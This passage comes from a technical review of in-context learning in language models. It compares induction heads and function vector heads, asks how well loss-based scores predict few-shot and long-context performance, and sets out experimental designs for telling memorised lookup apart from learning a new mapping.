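This helps to explain the result on the token-loss difference. A head that lowers the loss equally at positions 50 and 500 has no effect on the score, because its contribution cancels in the subtraction. The following figures are invented, but they have the pattern of the standard model:

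| Heads removed | Rise in loss at position 50 (nats) | Rise in loss at position 500 (nats) | Change in score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

In this example, removing the function vector heads does more harm at position 500, but only removing the induction heads changes the score. In the real standard model, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads to the end of the 4,096-token context. An ablation that barely changes the token-loss difference can therefore remove heads that matter a lot for predicting late tokens. Function vector heads may do something useful from early in a document, such as identifying the kind of continuation it calls for, though the ablations don't test this.

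The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads. Late in the context, losing induction heads raised their loss more than losing function vector heads did. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance also fell more in these models than in the standard one, even though the top function vector heads were still in place. Induction heads can therefore matter for both the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy, depending on how a model acquired its layers. In the grown model, this may be because copying layers also copies their induction heads. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model.

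Kapl and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at every position in the ablation for the token-loss difference, but only at the end of the prompt and while the model generated its answer in the ablation for the few-shot tasks. In the few-shot tasks, the heads therefore still operated normally on the examples. If induction heads help by processing the examples, the few-shot test would not measure that contribution.

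### Comparing models and checkpoints

A model with a higher token-loss difference could still be the better few-shot learner even if the two measures depend on different heads, but the evidence is mixed. The grown and looped models both had a higher token-loss difference than the standard model, but only the grown model also finished with a higher F1 on the 19 tasks; the looped model's F1 was close to the standard model's. Within each training run, the two measures mostly moved in opposite directions after the early jump in token-loss difference.

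Function vector scores don't reliably predict few-shot performance either. The grown model had the best F1 of the three but finished with lower function vector scores than the standard model. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in these scores with model size, and Llama 2's scores were very low. Removing a head can show that it matters, but that doesn't establish that the strength of a model's heads predicts its performance.

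The token-loss difference fails most clearly as a predictor when models differ in size. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same score in models of very different sizes, while few-shot accuracy generally rises with size. In *ICLEval*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast between copying and learning rules from examples. In their copying test, a random string of letters and digits appears in a passage, and the model has to complete the string from its first half. The rule tests include reordering words, extracting facts from a list, and working out how one list of numbers turns into another. The table gives the scores of the first LLaMA family.

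| Test | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a string from the passage | 87% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Order rules | 54% | 55% | 77% | 85% |
| Rules for extracting and counting | 27% | 32% | 46% | 47% |
| Mapping number lists | 42% | 47% | 53% | 58% |

Even a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 89% on the string test. If copying produces much of the token-loss difference, the difference should stay as flat across model sizes as the first row while rule learning improves. But not every test fits this pattern. Accuracy on formatting rules showed no steady trend with size, and neither did accuracy on a harder copying test that required looking up a key among many similar ones.

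### The order in which abilities appear

Copying and rule learning also develop at different times. Chen and colleagues tested checkpoints of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its score on the string test peaked before 10 billion tokens of training, while its scores on rule learning grew until about 200 billion and improved very slowly after that.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, divided in-context learning into three levels and tracked each while training a 20-layer model:

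- **Loss reduction** means that the model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones.
- **Format compliance** means that the model's answer has the same form as the answers in the examples, even if it is wrong.
- **Pattern discovery** means that the model applies the rule behind the examples and gives the right answer.

Artificial classification tasks were used to test the last two levels. In one, a fruit followed by a month has the label 0, as in "apple, January: 0", and a month followed by a fruit has the label 1. A model can follow the format by answering with any number, but it must find the rule to choose the right one reliably.

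Loss reduction began at the start of training. The model began to follow the format of the two-label tasks after about 1.6 billion tokens. With 20 examples, it produced the right format almost every time by about 4 billion tokens and chose labels with considerable accuracy at around 6 billion. Harder tasks, such as judging whether two words could be a verb and its object, typically took until about 8 billion tokens or later.

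Loss reduction appeared early partly because of how Ren and colleagues measured it. Their early window was the first 50 tokens, where the loss falls steeply as the model picks up cues about the kind of text. The usual score starts at position 50, and in Olsson and colleagues' larger models it stayed low until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By that measure, loss reduction might not have clearly preceded format compliance. The finding that format compliance precedes pattern discovery is more secure, because both are measured on the same prompts. It also fits the mechanism, since a model can produce the right format by copying any label from the examples. Ren and colleagues found that some heads' copying scores began to fall at about the time pattern discovery appeared, and they suggest that direct copying sometimes leads to wrong answers.

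In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads emerged after about 2 billion training tokens and function vector heads after about 34 billion. Induction scores then levelled off or declined slightly, while few-shot accuracy kept rising until training ended at about 300 billion tokens. The emergence times are approximate because the study tested only eight checkpoints per model.

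Few-shot accuracy started to rise around the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did, so function vector heads cannot explain the first improvement. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may contribute to it, and that function vector heads produce later gains. Their ablations can't test this because they removed heads only from fully trained models.

Individual heads also changed roles during training. Many of the final function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction heads may be an early version of function vector heads, although some function vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that function vector heads may combine induction with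 another mechanism, although removing those with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. If the first explanation is right, a model might need induction heads to develop few-shot learning even if it can do without most of them once trained.

### Training models to have more induction

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model to form more of them might improve its few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short artificial sequences into ordinary training text from the Pile. In one version, each sequence was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, so the model could predict the second half by induction. In another, the second half was reversed, and in a third, each sequence used one of the two orders at random.

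The chance of adding a sequence before each ordinary text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. At each size, all versions trained for the same number of steps and used the same compute as a model trained only on ordinary text. The results are averages over three seeds.

The added sequences produced strong induction heads in earlier layers at the two smaller sizes, but not at 1 billion parameters, where the model trained on ordinary text had earlier and higher peaks in induction scores. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method reliably increases induction activity is too strong for the largest model.

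On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, at each model size, at least one version with added sequences matched ordinary training to within about 0.3 percentage points. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models did about equally well at the two smaller sizes, but ordinary training was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. More induction at the smaller sizes therefore brought no clear gain in few-shot accuracy. The result at the largest size is hard to interpret because induction did not increase there.

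Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction head in each layer. This lowered the average score on the simpler tasks by 15% to 23% in the models trained on ordinary text, and by 5% to 15% in the models trained on repeated sequences. They attribute the smaller drop to spare induction heads in the models trained on repeated sequences. However, removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. They also did not exclude heads that act as function vector heads, so the results don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's.

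The experiment did not measure the token-loss difference, but it did measure perplexity on ordinary text, which was worse with the added sequences at every model size. In the smallest model, perplexity was 25.8 with repeated sequences and 21.8 without, a loss gap of 0.17 nats. The benchmark averages barely differed, so average loss was also a poor guide to few-shot performance, at least among models this small, which do badly on many of these benchmarks.

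### Loss and tasks with long prompts

The token-loss difference covers only the first 500 tokens of context, but some prompts contain hundreds of examples or whole books. Studies of these longer prompts usually compare task performance with perplexity, which reflects the loss rather than its fall across the context. They therefore test the more general claim that models that predict text better when given a long context also use that context better.

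Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, measured the perplexity of nine models on government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with the models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. The correlations were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. If perplexity were a useful predictor, they would be strongly negative, since lower perplexity should mean higher scores. The paper also cites work by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues on many-shot learning as earlier evidence that perplexity does not adequately reflect performance with long contexts.

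Fang and colleagues' explanation is that most tokens don't depend on the distant text. In one task, the model has to find the number on a named line among more than a thousand lines. Most of a typical answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the long context. When they varied the length of the prompt, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly did.

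The same dilution happens in ordinary text. In the government reports, Fang and colleagues found that the long context strongly affected the prediction of fewer than 10% of tokens. If the loss on each of those tokens rose by 2 nats, the average over all tokens would rise by less than 0.2 nats.

To avoid this dilution, they introduced LongPPL, the measure described earlier that covers only tokens that depend on distant text. They selected a token if the reference model's probabilities met two conditions:

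ln p(token | full context) − ln p(token | last 4,096 tokens) > 2

ln p(token | full context) > −2

The first condition means that the full context makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second means that the token's probability with the full context is at least 13.5%. The correlations with the three sets of task scores became −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84. When each model was used to select its own tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones.

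These correlations come from only nine models, so a measured value of −0.11 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.7 to 0.6. The models also use different tokenizers, which changes ordinary perplexity for reasons unrelated to long contexts. Many of the selected tokens are probably names and figures from earlier in the report, so LongPPL may be better at predicting how well a model looks things up than how well it learns a rule from examples.

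A training experiment supports the idea that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on books, giving more weight to tokens that the long context made easier to predict. After 100 steps, accuracy on the line-finding task was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the two methods differed by at most two or three percentage points on this task.

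Perplexity predicts performance better when the models are more alike. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* reports a significant correlation among versions of one base model adapted to long contexts by different methods. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) also found a general correlation among models that used exact attention. The exception was LM-Infinite, which lets each token attend only to the start of the text and to nearby tokens. It had good perplexity at 32,000 tokens but failed on tasks longer than 4,000 tokens. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, with a context of only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity on long texts as models built to handle them. A model can predict most tokens well from nearby text, so good perplexity doesn't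 show that it can use the rest of the context.

A large fall in perplexity may not be enough for success on a task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that adjusting how Llama 2 represents positions cut its perplexity on an arithmetic task from over 100 to 4.39 at 8,192 tokens, but warns that the lower perplexity did not necessarily mean successful reasoning.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, provide the closest test of late-position loss. They continued training Llama 3 on mixtures with different shares of long documents, then measured perplexity on the last 32,000 tokens of 64,000-token stretches of books. Perplexity kept improving as the share of long documents rose to 100%, but average performance on long-context tasks was best at 60% and much worse at 100%. Choosing the mixture by late-position loss would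 have given a model that did worse on those tasks.

Many-shot classification was an exception to the average result. These tasks had up to 151 classes and used numbers as labels, so the model had to learn from the examples which number stood for which class. Performance on them improved consistently with more long documents, in agreement with the loss. Results on other tasks, such as finding a value in a long file, disagreed with the loss only after the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Before that, the models also did better on these tasks with a high share of long documents. The loss may therefore have been a fair guide to the models before fine-tuning but a poor one afterwards.

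### Why researchers still use the score

Few-shot accuracy depends on the choice of tasks and examples, the wording of the prompt, and the rule for marking answers. The token-loss difference needs only a set of texts, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. Olsson and colleagues needed one run over their texts for each checkpoint.

The score also changes smoothly, whereas a model may get almost every answer wrong while getting closer to the right ones. On a two-choice task, raising the probability of the right label from 10% to 40% doesn't change the answer if the wrong label is still more probable, but it lowers the loss on the right label by 1.4 nats. Task scores can also miss abilities that a model can't yet show. Gao and colleagues found that gains on some long-context tasks appeared only after fine-tuning.

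The score is most useful as a guide to few-shot learning early in training. In the Pythia models, it rises steeply as induction heads form, and few-shot accuracy starts to improve at around the same time. A researcher who cannot test every checkpoint on few-shot tasks could use the jump in the score to choose which checkpoints to test first. After the jump, a flat or falling score is no evidence that few-shot learning has stopped improving, so researchers need to test the model on the tasks to track further progress.

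## How to test whether a new mapping is learned

A model can answer few-shot questions correctly either by learning a task from the examples or by recognising one it already knows. To tell these apart, a researcher needs sequences in which stored knowledge cannot supply the answers and copying can be measured separately. Defining "learning" also helps, because part of the dispute over whether models learn from their context is only about what the word means.

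### Which disagreements are about words

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* defines in-context learning broadly. A kind of sequence calls for it if the best predictor with access to everything so far beats the best predictor with only the current item and its position. (The paper prints this inequality backwards, but its wording is clear.) The paper concedes that its simplest case, repeating an item after a delay, hardly seems to count as learning. Still, a model trained on this task with lists of numbers can reproduce lists that were not in its training data, so it does take in new information.

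Riechers and colleagues describe in-context learning as "synchronization" to the hidden structure of the training data. The model infers which of the structures it knows produced the text, and where the text is in that structure. Their argument covers only sequences from the same distribution as the training data, and they leave other sequences to future work. Xie and colleagues similarly proposed that a model "locates" a concept it learned in training. Olsson and colleagues took no position on whether in-context learning locates something the model already knows or learns something new.

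What counts as learning is largely a choice of vocabulary. When a model predicts "Dursley" at the third mention, readers may call it learning, synchronisation or copying. They would all expect the model to give the name the same probability, so no experiment could distinguish these descriptions. The same is true of a model that estimates the bias of an unknown coin.

Other disagreements are about facts:

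- Does the loss fall on mappings that were absent from the training data?
- Does it fall for inputs whose answers the context has not yet shown?
- Which simpler predictor gives the same answers as the model?

A model should do well on a task absent from its training if it has acquired a general procedure for such tasks. If it can only locate tasks it was trained on, it should do badly however many examples it gets. The broad definition of in-context learning is compatible with either result.

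### Designing the test

1. Draw a new mapping at random for every sequence, so that the model cannot have stored it.
2. Score only the answers, leaving out the loss on inputs, separators and line breaks.
3. Separate queries about inputs that the context has already answered from queries about new inputs.
4. Run reference predictors on the same sequences. Useful ones include a predictor that guesses among the allowed answers, one that only looks up earlier answers, and the best possible predictor for the tasks in training.
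5. Compare the model's individual predictions with those of each reference, as well as the mean losses. Two predictors can have the same mean loss and still disagree on many queries.

The second step matters because models learn a format very quickly. Suppose each example has four tokens: an input, an arrow, an answer and a line break. If the loss on the arrow and on the line break falls from 5 nats each in the first example to zero by the third, the mean loss per token falls by 2.5 nats, even if the model has learned nothing about the mapping.

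Even the loss on the answers can fall for this reason. A model that assigns equal probability to 50 labels has a loss of 3.9 nats. Once it predicts only the two labels in use, its loss falls to 0.69 nats, although it still gives each a probability of one half. The references should therefore include a predictor that is given only the set of allowed answers.

### An example that lookup can solve

The test uses ten made-up words as keys. For each sequence, a new coin toss gives each key the label A or B. Each trial shows a key, drawn at random from all ten, followed by its label.

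A lookup predictor remembers the labels it has been shown. If the key has appeared before, its loss is zero. If not, it gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The chance that a key has not appeared in n earlier trials is 0.9ⁿ, so

expected loss after n trials = 0.9ⁿ × 0.693

On the eleventh trial the average loss is 0.349 × 0.693 = 0.242 nats, which is 0.451 nats lower than on the first trial. This fall is larger than the typical token-loss difference on ordinary text, but the loss on keys that have not appeared is still 0.693 nats. The average falls because more of the queries use keys that have already appeared, just as later tokens in ordinary text are more often copyable.

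No predictor could do better here, because one key's label contains no information about another's. A test with independent random labels can therefore show whether a model remembers pairs, but not whether it can find a rule, which requires inputs that have something in common.

Suppose instead that five of the keys are animals and five are fruits. One coin toss decides the label for all the animals, and another decides the label for all the fruits. A predictor that uses the two groups needs only one example from each. The table gives the expected losses, in nats, of this predictor and the lookup predictor on these sequences.

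| Trials so far | Lookup, all keys | Lookup, new keys | Groups, all keys | Groups, new keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.693 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.242 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Both predictors improve on average over all keys, but only the one that uses the groups improves on new keys. One remaining objection is that a model knows from training which words are animals and only has to recognise which of four possible mappings applies. This objection is weaker when there are more possible mappings, and the experiments below use much larger families of mappings.

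### Finding neighbours on a grid

Lookup alone can produce a large fall in loss in a test that Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) used on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They arranged 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave the model the words in the order of a random walk, in which each step goes to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. They measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to the current word's neighbours.

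Accuracy began to rise rapidly once the context was long enough. Shortly before that, the average internal vectors for words next to each other on the grid had moved close together, and a two-dimensional plot of the vectors looked like the grid. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week around a ring in a shuffled order, the model came to follow the new order, although the usual order remained the strongest pattern in its vectors.

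To test whether the model was only memorising, they compared it with a predictor that succeeds as soon as the current word has appeared before. For n words and a context of l words, they put the chance of that at

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

Park and colleagues also tried a version that needs two earlier appearances. Neither version matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then quickly. They concluded that memorisation could not explain the result.

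This rules out a lookup that works perfectly from the first or second appearance, but not a less efficient one, such as induction heads that copy more strongly as pairs recur. Copying whatever followed the current word earlier always gives a valid answer, because adjacent words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid. The pattern in the vectors is not decisive either, because a previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and on this walk the preceding word is always a neighbour.

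A better reference would store edges, meaning the links between neighbouring words, instead of words. The grid has 24 edges, and the walk can cross each in two directions. If we treat the steps as independent, the chances after 50 steps are as follows:

| What the context has already shown | Chance after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| The current word | 96% |
| The next step, in either direction | 88% |
| The next step, in the same direction | 65% |

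An induction head can copy "bird" after "apple" only if the walk has already gone from "apple" to "bird". If the walk has gone only from "bird" to "apple", the model must have learned that steps are reversible to predict "bird". If it has gone in neither direction, the model has to infer the edge from the rest of the grid. Measuring the loss separately in these three cases would show how much the model does beyond copying steps it has already seen.

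A large fall in the overall loss doesn't show that a model has learned more than a list of edges. A predictor that knows only the 16 words has a loss of 2.77 nats, and one that knows the whole grid has a mean loss of 1.13 nats. Given a long enough walk, a predictor that only stores edges would achieve nearly all of that reduction.

### New regression tasks

In linear regression, lookup is useless because inputs never repeat. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples, each made of an input of eight random numbers and an output:

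y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The eight weights w define a task and stay the same throughout a sequence. The model has to predict each y from the examples before it. Its loss is the squared error, so it isn't measured in nats.

The training data contained a fixed number of tasks, M, and the test used new ones. For this problem, the best predictors are known exactly. The first is best for the M training tasks. It averages their weights, giving task i a share proportional to

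exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A task whose total error is larger by 1 therefore gets only 14% as much weight. This predictor locates the task among those it knows.

The second, ridge regression, is best when the weights could be any numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With the inputs so far as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as a vector y, its estimate is

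w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

This is ordinary least squares with the coefficients shrunk slightly towards zero. It doesn't rely on a list of tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

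The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks depended on the number of tasks. With up to about 2¹⁴ tasks, more sequences made the model specialise in those tasks. Beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, they made it more like ridge regression instead. This is surprising because the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise the tasks. In the standard set-up, it received 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 2¹⁵ tasks.

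Raventós and colleagues tested two other explanations for the transformer's success on new tasks. The model might have stored the training tasks imprecisely, so that its memory of them also covered new ones. To test this, they blurred the first predictor by the amount that made it best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. The model might also have needed more training to specialise in the training tasks. But when they trained a smaller model for four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

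This is evidence against the view that models only locate tasks from their training. It also shows a limit of the argument from the entropy floor, which describes how a model behaves if it predicts its training data as well as possible. Here, the best predictor of the training data locates tasks, but the transformer behaved differently and had a slightly higher training loss as a result.

The new tasks were still linear, with weights from the same distribution as the training tasks. A defender of synchronisation could fairly say that the model had synchronised to the whole family of linear tasks, but could then no longer claim that the model can only find tasks it was trained on.

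The loss curve alone could have suggested the opposite conclusion because, as with the coins, identifying one of 64 stored tasks should take fewer examples than estimating eight unknown numbers. The model that cannot learn new tasks would therefore look like the faster learner on the training tasks. Its error may fall somewhat even on new tasks, because the closest stored task is often better than none.

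In regression, a researcher can also split the fall in error into two scores. With eight unknown weights, one score can cover roughly the first eight examples, which identify the task, and the other can cover later examples, which refine the estimate by averaging out the noise. A model could improve on one score during training and get worse on the other, which a single score would hide.

Hoogland and colleagues found a different kind of divergence in a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. They drew a new task for every sequence, so the model had no fixed list of tasks to memorise. In the first 1,000 training steps, it learned to predict zero, which is the best guess without any context. Its in-context learning then improved until about step 40,000. From there to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse at using the context when the inputs were unusually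 large.

The formula for y applies to inputs of any size, so a model that had learned regression in general should have predicted y accurately for all of them. This model's procedure had instead become specialised for the inputs it usually received. A score computed only on typical sequences would have improved steadily.

### New formal languages

Regression has a single formula and so lacks the many kinds of dependency found in text. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a test called RegBench, which is closer to text but still has known rules. Each language comes from a randomly generated machine with 4 to 12 states besides its starting state. At each step the machine moves to another state and emits a symbol, choosing among one to four options with equal probability. The model receives 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the machines in the test never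 appear in training.

A predictor given the machine and its current state has a loss of ln m when there are m options. If all four numbers of options are equally common, its mean loss is 0.79 nats. A predictor given only the alphabet, which has 11 symbols on average, has a loss of about 2.4 nats. The loss can therefore fall substantially, and since the language is new, a model that achieves this must have adapted to something it was not trained on.

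To test what the model has learned from the context, Akyürek and colleagues compared it with two kinds of predictor that use only the strings in the context. An n-gram predictor finds earlier occurrences of the last n − 1 symbols and counts which symbols followed them. The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the machine that generated the strings. The best possible predictor would weigh every possible machine by how well it fits the strings, but nobody knows how to compute that efficiently.

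They measured how far apart two predictors are by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. These are the distances from a 12-layer transformer, averaged over the first 100 symbols:

| Compared with | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| n-gram frequencies combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
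| 3-gram predictor | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| The true language | 0.36 |

So the transformer's predictions were closest to those of predictors that count short sequences. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram predictor (a distance of 0.20) than to a 3-gram predictor (0.25). The attention heads were consistent with this. In an eight-layer model, one head attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, like an induction head that matches two tokens instead of one. It did not seem to prefer symbols that the machine had emitted in the same state.

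This is weaker evidence against reconstructing the machine than it may appear, because after at most 100 symbols even the best possible predictor would be unsure which machine produced them, and its predictions would also differ from the true language. Akyürek and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal vectors to predict whether two positions came from the same state, and these were more accurate for transformers than for other architectures. The transformers therefore seem to contain some information about the states, even if counting explains most of their predictions.

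Akyürek and colleagues also built n-gram heads into models with 340 million parameters. This reduced perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats. So counting longer matches is useful outside artificial languages, and it probably accounts for some of the fall in loss across the context on ordinary text.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also used artificial languages from RegBench, and found that grown and looped models predicted them better than a standard model did. Both models' predictions were already closer to the true language after roughly 15 symbols of the first string, and their advantage peaked around the fourth string. The looped model's predictions on RegBench were better in absolute terms, though its greater width may have helped. Its loss curve on ordinary text alone could not rule out that it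 merely started from worse predictions.

However, a model might get closer to the true language either by reconstructing more of the machine or by counting short sequences more efficiently. Measuring the distance to n-gram predictors for all three models would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Patterns of arbitrary tokens

The regression and RegBench models were trained only on the kind of problem in the test. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models trained on ordinary text can follow new patterns, by testing the Pythia models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. A random sequence is very unlikely to have occurred in the training data, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

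In one task, each example is a list of random tokens followed by the token at a fixed place in the list, such as the third. The query is a list of new tokens, so a predictor that only looks up earlier answers would fail because the right answer has not been an answer before. In another task, the model has to copy a sequence even though a stretch in the middle has different tokens the second time.

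The models could follow such patterns, so their in-context learning goes beyond repeating memorised text. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, and this gap tended to stabilise as training went on. A program that picked out the third item of a list would work equally well with any tokens, so Niu and colleagues reject the idea that models run a purely symbolic procedure.

Another possible explanation is that models represent rare tokens poorly because they have seen them less often in training. A sound procedure could then fail because its inputs are bad, just as a person who knows how to alphabetise names may struggle with a list in an unfamiliar script. Under either explanation, the result shows that a model's success at following a pattern depends on the pattern's contents.

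This dependence is easy to miss. Olsson and colleagues left out the most common and the rarest tokens when they tested for induction heads, and a loss curve for ordinary text averages mostly over common tokens. Either measure could make a model seem to handle all tokens alike. A test that uses keys of different frequencies and reports the loss for each frequency group would show whether it does.

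The third-item task also shows how hard it is to rule out recognition in a model trained on ordinary text. The tokens are new, but the rule "give the third item" may well have appeared in the training data. Passing the test therefore shows that the model can apply a rule to new tokens, but not that it can learn a new rule.

### Format before content

Text-trained models can also continue sequences of numbers that follow a physical law. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) used the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the components of an alloy separate. They computed solutions from random starting conditions and recorded the value at 14 points along a line at each time step. They rescaled the values to three-digit numbers and wrote them with commas between points and semicolons between time steps. They then gave these numbers,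 without instructions, to Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had to predict the next time step.

Bao and colleagues describe three stages as the number of time steps grows:

- With two time steps, the models predicted the commas almost perfectly, but their numbers had little to do with the equation.
- With between two and ten, the errors fell quickly while the models became less certain, spreading their probability over more numbers.
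- With ten or more, the models became more certain again and the errors kept falling, though more slowly.

The middle stage shows that a model's confidence is not a reliable measure of learning, because the models were more confident when they were wrong than when they had begun to improve.

The layout can also make a loss curve misleading. Each time step takes 28 tokens, half of which are separators. The average loss over all tokens would fall steeply at the start as the model learned the format. A score based on two positions could be even more misleading. If the sequence starts with a number, every even-numbered token is a separator, so a score comparing the 50th and 500th tokens would be close to zero. The 51st and 501st tokens are both numbers, so comparing them would give a very different score.

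Bao and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of standard numerical methods that use the equation. With ten or more time steps, the largest model's error was as low as that of the numerical methods, and sometimes lower, even though the model was not given the equation. But part of the improvement with more time steps may not come from the longer context. The total time covered was fixed, so adding steps also made each one shorter. The values change less over a shorter step, which makes the next state easier to predict by any method. Simply repeating the last state would give an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the step length, and the models' errors shrank at about the same rate.

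Bao and colleagues guarded against this in part by choosing settings in which the values changed substantially between steps. They also found that simple methods of continuing a sequence could not account for the models' predictions over several steps. A more direct check would remove the earliest time steps from the context while keeping the step length and the target fixed. One could then compare the model with a reference predictor that estimates, from the same context, how each value depends on its neighbours one step earlier. If the model matched that predictor on new starting conditions and did better than repeating the last state, the case that it had learned the dynamics from the context would be much stronger.
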